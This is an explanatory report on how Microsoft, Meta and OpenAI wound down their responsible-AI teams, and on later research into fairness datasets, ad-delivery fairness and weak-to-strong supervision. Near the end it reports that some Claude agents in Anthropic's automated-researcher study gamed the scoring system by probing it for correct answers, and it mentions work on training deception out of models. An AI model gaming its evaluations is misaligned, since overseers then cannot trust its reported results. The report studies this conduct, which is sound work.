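- Create a marketplace, so that someone who searches for an artist's name sees that artist's work for sale.

Blocking names would have been much simpler, though a user can describe a style without naming anyone. The marketplace could have earned artists some money, but Microsoft would have had to build a new business to run it.

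Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible-AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

The launch announcement fits the employees' account of the two proposals. It covered filters for offensive prompts, measures against bias, and OpenAI's removal of explicit sexual and violent material from the training data. It did not mention artists, and Microsoft advised users to include "the art style you'd like to emulate".

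Microsoft later gave artists a weaker form of the first proposal. Living artists could report their names to have the company limit images associated with them, according to an early FAQ quoted in PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*. By May 2024, Microsoft also offered this option to celebrities and organisations, according to its *What is Image Creator?*. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator* shows that the option was still available in January 2026.

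The memo's proposal would have protected every living artist automatically, whereas Microsoft's process requires artists to know about the tool and file a request. Microsoft doesn't explain what "limit" means, and it seems to have published no count of requests. Its written content policy in March 2026 covered sexual content, violence, hate speech and deception, but had no rule on artists' names or styles. An underlying model may still refuse some prompts that use them, which a policy page wouldn't show.

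Microsoft could block a name from prompts and briefly did so with "Disney", as 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won't Incur Disney's Wrath* reported. Adobe has gone further with AI images submitted to its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars contributors from using an artist's name in the prompt.

Image Creator now also offers image models that Microsoft built itself. A case study of the first two in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists the key risks as explicit violence, nudity and child safety. In testing, the developers found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children nobody had asked for, and they tightened the filter even though it would then block some harmless pictures. For the second model, they reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand.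 This work before release was thorough, but the key risks do not include the imitation of living artists.

### From about 30 people to none

Microsoft cut Ethics and Society to about seven people, down from about 30 in 2020, in a reorganisation the same month it launched Image Creator. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery explained the decision. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team had always been concerned about the harm Microsoft might do to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures had not changed. He said the work was moving to the product teams.

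The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft summoned them to a video call for a "business critical update" and told them it was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs.

Microsoft did not mention speed in public. It told Platformer that its responsible-AI staff had increased over six years. A spokesperson made the same comparison to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, and added that investment had grown as the technology evolved. Neither statement included a headcount. Because the comparison starts in about 2017, the total could have grown over the whole period and still fallen since 2020.

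Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the company when she visited several years earlier. She thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft still had other groups working on responsible AI, and its research division kept a group on fairness and accountability.

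### What became of the toolkit

The toolkit stayed online for at least 19 months after the team ended. In October 2024 its page, Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, still listed Judgment Call, harms modelling and Community Jury. The team's leader had promised to add practices regularly, but the only other entry was guidance on making cloud computing more sustainable, which came from a different programme.

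By July 2025 Microsoft had shortened the page and dropped Community Jury. By May 2026 it had rewritten it as a page on "responsible engineering" that kept only harms modelling, now described as an "informal framework". Microsoft had therefore kept the toolkit available for some time without developing it before making these cuts.

Other organisations preserved parts of the team's work. Anyone can run a session of Judgment Call using UXP2's instructions, and the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), written with an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, is a case study of Microsoft's responsible-design tools and processes. Neither shows that an independent group has developed the methods further.

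Some of the questions in harms modelling also appear in Microsoft's internal reviews. In its Impact Assessment Guide, Microsoft asks product teams to list the people a system affects and the possible benefits and harms to each. Ethics reviews commonly start this way, so the overlap doesn't prove that the Office of Responsible AI took the questions from Ethics and Society. But it may explain why Microsoft dropped the public version, since product teams already had to answer similar questions in an official form.

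### The Office of Responsible AI since 2023

The Office of Responsible AI has become the centre of Microsoft's review system, and its reports contain the best public evidence for the company's claim that the work continued. A product or customer project goes to a Sensitive Uses review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

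The team that runs these reviews has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026, so the earlier years must have averaged fewer than 250. In the same twelve months, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features for a separate review before release, about ten per working day. To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the applicable requirements.

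In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme, which examines new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, and gives product teams guidance before a formal policy exists. Former members of Ethics and Society had described their job in similar terms.

Product groups also have their own responsible-AI "champions", as Montgomery's plan implied. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, co-leads the council that oversees the programme with Scott, whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited in 2022. Responsible AI therefore has powerful sponsors, but they also have a strong interest in launching products.

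The number of reviews would rise with the number of AI products even if the reviews became more superficial. Microsoft doesn't report how many products the reviewers rejected or delayed. Its case studies describe what reviewers found and how developers responded, but they cover products that went on to launch.

The annual reports also start too late for a comparison, because none dates from the years when Ethics and Society existed. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) was the second in the series, and *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers the third.

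### Work with no public record

Most of the team's daily work cannot be followed from outside the company. The gaps include:

- The rules it wrote for product teams.
- Its memos, apart from the passages about Image Creator that Platformer quoted.
- Its last project, on the risks of adding OpenAI's technology throughout Microsoft's products. Members were still working on it when Microsoft eliminated the team.
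- The effect of its advice, such as whether a session of Judgment Call ever changed a product.
- The later work of its members. Platformer reported that most of them moved to other jobs at Microsoft but named neither the people nor their new teams.

The 2019 paper on Judgment Call lists three authors whose later work can be traced, but most of the team's members were not among them. Publications therefore can't show whether the people Microsoft moved in October 2022 kept doing ethics work in their new teams, as Montgomery had said they would.

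## Meta's fairness tools and datasets after its Responsible AI team was dispersed

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team published little that outsiders could follow. Researchers at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, published far more, including a method for comparing a model's errors across groups, two datasets of pictures and videos for testing, and the design of an advertising system that a US court oversaw until June 2026. Not all of these researchers belonged to the two teams that Meta broke up.

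Responsible Innovation, the first of those teams, advised on products. For example, it told Facebook Dating not to offer a race filter, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*. When Meta dissolved the team in September 2022, a spokesman said the money was better spent on "more issue-specific teams", according to the Wall Street Journal text quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*.

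Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, checked the company's AI models. Layoffs earlier in 2023 had left "a shell of a team", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, which cites Business Insider. On 18 November 2023 Meta said it was moving most of the remaining members to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, to bring them closer to its core products. It said they would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", according to the Reuters report in The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023).

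### Fairness Flow

Fairness Flow was Facebook's internal toolkit for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups. The company never released it, but *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) described how a fairness team at Facebook made such comparisons in working products.

An invented medical case illustrates the method. A test sorts patients into four categories of cancer risk, and a doctor decides that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving someone unnecessary chemotherapy. If a patient's risk is p, the expected harm is 4p without treatment and 1 − p with it. The two are equal when p is 1/5, so the doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%.

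| Risk category | Women with cancer | Men with cancer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Don't treat |
| 17% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | Don't treat |
| 25% | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | Treat |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 | Treat |
| Cancers missed | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | |

The doctor applies one rule to everybody and still misses a much larger share of the men's cancers. Many fairness researchers would want the error rates for men and women to be equal. Bakalar and colleagues disagreed, because that would mean treating more low-risk men or fewer high-risk women, harming at least one group without helping the other.

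They compared the risk at the cut-off instead. Suppose the doctor treated men from the 17% risk category up, but women only from 25%. Those cut-offs make sense only if a missed cancer is five times as bad as needless treatment for men and three times as bad for women. Unless the doctor believes that, the cut-offs are a mistake.

On Facebook, the decision might be whether to remove a post for bullying. The team would take posts that scored close to the cut-off and estimate, for each group of users, what share really were bullying. If the shares were 80% for one group and 60% for another (invented numbers), Facebook would be removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence. Bakalar and colleagues adapted the approach to the human reviewers whose judgements train the model, since reviewers can also be stricter with one group.

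A model can pass this check and still serve one group badly. If a cancer test separates sick people from healthy people less well among men than among women, doctors will miss more of the men's cancers even with identical cut-offs, and the remedy is a better test. Bakalar and colleagues knew this, and noted that the fairness efforts with the most practical success had mostly added training data for neglected groups. They also treated whether a product or rule is fair in the first place as a separate question from the statistics.

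The toolkit was internal, so there is no public code or download count to show whether Meta's engineers still use it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had led Responsible AI and later worked on a different subject as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

### The datasets

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes Casual Conversations, a dataset of 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five American cities who were paid to talk on camera. The participants agreed to the use of their likenesses and gave their own age and gender. Eight raters judged their skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight. The licence allows testing models on the videos but forbids training on them.

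Facebook had already used some of the videos in a contest for software that detects deepfakes, so Hazirbas and colleagues could check how the five winning programs had done on different groups of people. All five scored lowest on the two darkest of the six skin types. Most of the genuine videos that all five wrongly called fake showed people with darker skin. The third-place program was more consistent across age, gender and lighting than the winner. The skin scale is crude, as Hazirbas and colleagues admitted. Three of its six types describe white skin and only one describes black skin.

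Meta researchers reused the videos in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). A second version of the dataset followed in 2023, with about 5,600 people from seven countries.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks. It uses about 32,000 photographs from an existing Meta collection. Trained annotators hired in several parts of the world drew a box around each of the 50,000 people in the photographs and chose one of 52 occupations or pastimes for each person, such as hairdresser or guitarist. They also recorded hair, tattoos, lighting, and how old and how masculine or feminine the person looked. Three annotators rated each person's skin on a ten-shade scale and could choose several shades.

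Researchers can therefore ask whether a model that finds people in pictures is worse at finding those with dark skin, and whether the gap widens for those who also have coily hair. Gustafson and colleagues found differences between groups in every kind of model they tested, including those that name what is in a picture and those that outline it. But their labels record how strangers saw each person, whereas participants in Casual Conversations gave their own age and gender.

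Google had released a comparable dataset, More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP), in 2021. The most ambitious successor came from Sony AI, a research division that has kept its ethics group. Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025.

| Dataset | Maker and year | People | Material | Source of the labels on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | Google, 2021 | 454,000 | 100,000 images | Annotators |
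| Casual Conversations | Facebook, 2021 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Participants for age and gender, raters for skin |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | Meta, 2023 | About 5,600 | About 26,000 videos | Mostly participants, raters for skin |
| FACET | Meta, 2023 | About 50,000 | About 32,000 images | Annotators |
| FHIBE | Sony AI, 2025 | 1,981 | 10,318 images | Participants for age, pronouns and ancestry |

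The people pictured in FHIBE came from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid them, obtained their consent and let them withdraw it later. The dataset's detailed labels help researchers measure a model's errors and find their causes. For instance, some models made more mistakes with people who use the pronoun "she", and Sony's researchers traced part of the gap to those people's more varied hairstyles.

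FHIBE averages only about 24 people per country, so comparisons between narrow groups will be noisy. FACET is still the better choice for someone who needs many people doing many different things. Sony's team had no connection to Meta's, so this line of research didn't depend on Meta, although Meta appears not to have released a successor to either of its own datasets.

FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, released FACET two months before the company dispersed its Responsible AI team. The dispersal did not break up FAIR, and fairness research continued inside the company. In 2024 Melissa Hall, who co-wrote both *Fairness On The Ground* and the FACET paper, published work with another FACET author, Candace Ross, on judging how well image generators depict different parts of the world.

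### The advertising system

Facebook may show a housing ad mostly to people of one race even when the advertiser asks to reach all adults in a city. This can happen because its software picks the people it predicts will respond, and those predictions can differ by group. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over this under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta settled within the week, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became its Variance Reduction System.

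Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, who built it at Meta, described how it works:

1. Meta calculates a baseline from the people the advertiser asked to reach, weighted by how many ads each of them saw in the past 30 days. If women saw 60% of those ads, the baseline for women is 60%.
2. As the new ad runs, Meta counts its impressions (each showing of the ad to anyone) by gender and by race. Few users tell Meta their race, so it estimates the racial breakdown from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
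3. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the baseline and the actual shares. With a baseline of 50% men and 50% women and an actual audience of 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would close the gap.
4. Ads compete in an automatic auction for each space on a user's screen. A model decides whether to raise the housing ad's bid for that user. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the current skew, without the user's race or gender.

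The settlement required that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% stay below 10% variance by gender and 81% stay below 10% variance by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results every four months, but Meta paid the reviewer and supplied the data.

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They bought pairs of identical ads for things such as golf and a hair product, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They tested 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for gender, and ran each ad for a day on a $20 budget. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so they built audiences from North Carolina's voter records and inferred race from location.

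Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was mostly small to begin with. But Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look close to their own average. Still, very different ads reached similar audiences, which is good evidence that the system was steering them towards a common target.

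Along with the improvement, the system reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. For the hair product, which Meta showed disproportionately to Black users and women without the system, both of the groups compared saw the ad less in four of six tests, an effect researchers call levelling down. The loss was avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

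Imana and colleagues also found two loopholes in the settlement. Its targets count impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would look balanced. The targets also count every ad equally, no matter how many impressions it gets. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the race target would allow, the system would not cover about 79% of impressions. They had no evidence that Meta had done so.

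Meta had volunteered to apply the system to job and credit ads, without binding targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad on three audiences:

| How they labelled the ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| No label | 60–65% |

The system worked where a court could enforce its use, but did much less where Meta had only promised to use it. One ad is weak evidence, but the difference is large.

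*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the test for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system ignores combinations of race and gender. The system also leaves out disability and other grounds named in the government's complaint.

In 2019 Aleksandra Korolova and Miranda Bogen, then at Upturn, co-wrote one of the first studies to show skewed ad delivery on Facebook. Bogen joined Facebook and co-wrote both *Fairness On The Ground* and the 2023 paper on the advertising system, then left to run the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. Korolova co-wrote the 2025 test. Imana and colleagues used only what any advertiser can buy, so others can repeat their work without Meta's help.

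According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the system ran until 27 June 2026. Neither side seems to have said publicly whether Meta has kept it running since. From July 2026, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products must state whether they want Meta's automatic audience tool, according to the company's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026). This shows that Meta still treats these ads as special categories, but not what it does about the bidding. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the numerical targets came from the settlement. Unless the parties extended the settlement, housing ads now have no such targets, as was the case for job ads when Imana and colleagues tested them.

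### From bias to harmful content

On 7 December 2023, 19 days after announcing the dispersal, Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers of generative AI. One was CyberSecEval, which tests whether a language model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Another was Llama Guard, a language model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and identifies any rule it breaks. The first version's six categories covered violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning, and developers could substitute their own. Meta has since updated Llama Guard several times, and Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, also checks images.

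Llama Guard classifies one piece of text at a time, while the method in *Fairness On The Ground* compares decisions across many people. A chatbot could therefore pass Llama Guard on every answer and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. It would also take a fairness test to find out whether Llama Guard itself flags harmless messages about some groups more often than others, as the early version of Google's Perspective tool did.

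Meta's reports on its language models show a similar change. In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta counted how often the training text mentioned different pronouns and identities, and measured whether the model wrote more warmly about some groups than others. In the Llama 3 report a year later, the main safety measures were how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 discussed bias mainly as a political matter, saying that leading models "historically have leaned left", a change of meaning that a keyword count of papers on "bias" would miss.

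The dispersal probably didn't cause the shift. The transferred staff could not have built Llama Guard in nineteen days, so Meta must have started on it while the Responsible AI team still existed. Much of the Llama 2 report's safety section already dealt with harmful requests. Meta's products were changing from systems that rank and classify people's posts to systems that write text, and the new systems could do obvious harm in a single answer. The shift was incomplete, since Hall and Ross were still publishing on fairness at FAIR in 2024.

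## OpenAI's Superalignment team and research on supervising stronger models

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team to prepare for AI systems whose work people can't check because the systems know more than people do. The responsible-AI teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta mostly studied decisions that people can check, such as whether a post is bullying.

### The plan

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A solution would have to include evidence that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

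The team intended to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a very large scale to align stronger systems step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the goal as a "trustworthy" researcher. Trust is the difficult part, because a system that did the research badly or dishonestly could pass its faults on to its successors. OpenAI planned three stages of work on the first such system:

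1. Train it on tasks that people can't grade reliably. Other AI systems would help people with the grading, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model extends what it learns on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Check the trained system with the automated searches of its behaviour and internals.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models, to find out whether the checks catch them.

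Much of this work began before the Superalignment team was formed. Leike's previous alignment team at OpenAI was already training models to help people evaluate answers and to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on. In December 2023 the team published an experiment with a substitute, in which a small model played the human supervisor and a large model played the system that is smarter than its supervisor. For each task, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did the following:

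1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. They called this the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy of the large model trained on weak labels − accuracy of the small model) ÷ (strong ceiling − accuracy of the small model)

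Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% right after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that copied all the small model's answers, including the mistakes, would get 60% right and have a PGR of zero.

A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned something about whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's knowledge to use, rather than teach it, and flawed labels may be enough for this.

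Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
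| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially with larger students |
| Reward modelling (predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred) | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings added about 10 to 20 points |

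Ordinary training penalises the large model whenever it disagrees with a weak label. The added confidence term rewards it for being confident in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it. In the invented example, a PGR of 80% would bring the large model to 84% accuracy.

Reward modelling had the worst results, and it matters most for OpenAI's purposes because it turns people's ratings into a training signal for chatbots. At a PGR of 10%, the large model in the example would get only 63% of questions right. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. None of their improvements worked in all three settings.

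They also found that large models can overfit to a weak supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it was starting to learn those mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied the mistakes less than smaller students.

Burns and colleagues discussed two ways in which the experiment is easier than the real problem. First, a future model will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors, whereas GPT-4 was not trained to imitate a small language model. Second, people had already written on the web about many of the topics in the tests, so GPT-4's training data probably included the right answers in some form, but no web page will contain examples of abilities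 that no human has. To check how much the second difference matters, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, which is reassuring, though it was a single test on images.

The team released code for the experiment, which anyone can run with two models of different sizes, so other researchers could continue the work without OpenAI's systems.

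### Models that criticise code

The team's other approach was to improve the human supervisor. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They needed code with known mistakes, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT then wrote several critiques of the altered code, the contractors ranked them, and the team trained it to write critiques that people would rank highly.

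Reviewers preferred the AI-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on bugs that contractors had inserted, and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. The human critics were experienced contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that some people could probably do better than the model.

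CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. This supports the idea behind scalable oversight, at least for code, where a person can often confirm a bug by running the program. It is weaker evidence for tasks where the person can't check the criticism either.

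McAleese and colleagues described their paper as the work of "the superalignment scalable oversight team", but because of publication lag it came out weeks after OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment.

### Grants for outsiders

OpenAI also paid people outside the company to work on the problem. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million fund, set up with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

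The grant announcement listed weak-to-strong generalisation first among its subjects, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight. It came before the awards, so it can't show which later papers the grants funded. But it does mean that OpenAI was moving part of the agenda into universities while the team still existed.

### The computing power and the end of the team

The team lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later, on 17 May. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

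Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The team received far less in the regular quarterly budget. Senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

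Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. If spending was steady within each year, the team should have received about 17% after ten months on the first reading, about 4% on the second and less than 2% on the third. "Nothing close to 20%" clearly breaks the promise on the first reading but might be compatible with the third. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The team was only the main part of that effort, so OpenAI could in principle count other teams' work towards the total.

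The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Under either account, the team got its best-known result with little computing power, and one source told Kahn that the shortage stopped the more ambitious projects.

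OpenAI told Axios that it had begun integrating the team's work into its research teams "weeks ago". If so, the company had started to break up the team before its leaders resigned. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post, calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling future models to testing models under development.

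### Who left

The departures included a much larger share of the weak-to-strong paper's authors than of the CriticGPT paper's. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten people who had left by August 2024, including the team's two leaders. Five of them were among the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Leike was the only one of the CriticGPT paper's six authors on the list. The other five people Goldman named wrote neither paper. Her list gave only examples, so other authors may also have left.

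Kokotajlo, who worked in governance research at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. His account is second-hand and doesn't identify the projects, but it is consistent with OpenAI's claim of integration. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, OpenAI's later papers understate what its researchers kept doing. The company reorganised its safety staff again in 2026, which makes their work even harder to follow. The team's interpretability work, on sparse autoencoders and automated explanations of neurons, involved other people and had a separate history.

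### Theory from other researchers

Outside researchers took up weak-to-strong generalisation quickly, partly because it resembled training on unreliable labels, which machine-learning researchers had studied for years. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* drew on that literature and appeared in May 2024, the month OpenAI closed the team.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the large model can do, which depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, so that when it is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. Training also has to stop before the large model absorbs the supervisor's errors, which matches what Burns and colleagues had seen in reward modelling. For tasks that predict a quantity,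 the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the large model beats the supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree.

These results help explain the 2023 experiment but also limit what can be expected from it. If the supervisor's quality limits how well supervision works, human supervisors have to be fairly good judges of the task, and OpenAI created the Superalignment team because they might not be.

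### The same experiment at Anthropic

The most direct continuation came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, where Leike and Kirchner both went to work. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and three colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The project combined Superalignment's central experiment with its long-term plan by having AI agents do the research on weak-to-strong supervision.

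Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague starting suggestion, and shared findings and code. They tried to raise the PGR for two small open models, a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with about 4 billion. The main test was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares the results with those of two human researchers, who spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. One of those methods trained the student to write critiques for the teacher, much as CriticGPT wrote critiques for people.

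| | Human researchers | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days for two people | 5 days, 800 hours in total |
| PGR on chat preferences | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Cost | Not given | About $18,000 |

The 0.97 needs some discounting. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring system, so they were partly optimising for the test. Some cheated, for example by changing the answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues, who wrote that none of them had predicted these tricks, caught and disqualified such entries.

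Tests on other subjects are better evidence. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

Anthropic then tried an agent-made method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 seems not to have been tested this way. The tested method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the large model's own preferences. On Anthropic's real data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspected that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude.

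### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

Researchers on Anthropic's fellows programme, which the company funds, extended the idea to problems beyond weak supervision. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (March 2026) presented an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. A larger study followed in August, and Kirchner was again an author. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of failure to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip, and a run could last 48 hours.

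They measured the share of the safety gap closed, which works like PGR except that the ceiling is a perfect score. If a model scores 40% on an honesty test and reaches 70% after training, it has closed (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 50% of the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

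For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's chart compares the best of roughly 150 attempts by the agents (85%) with the average of six people's proposals (20%). The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals, and the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues concluded only that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

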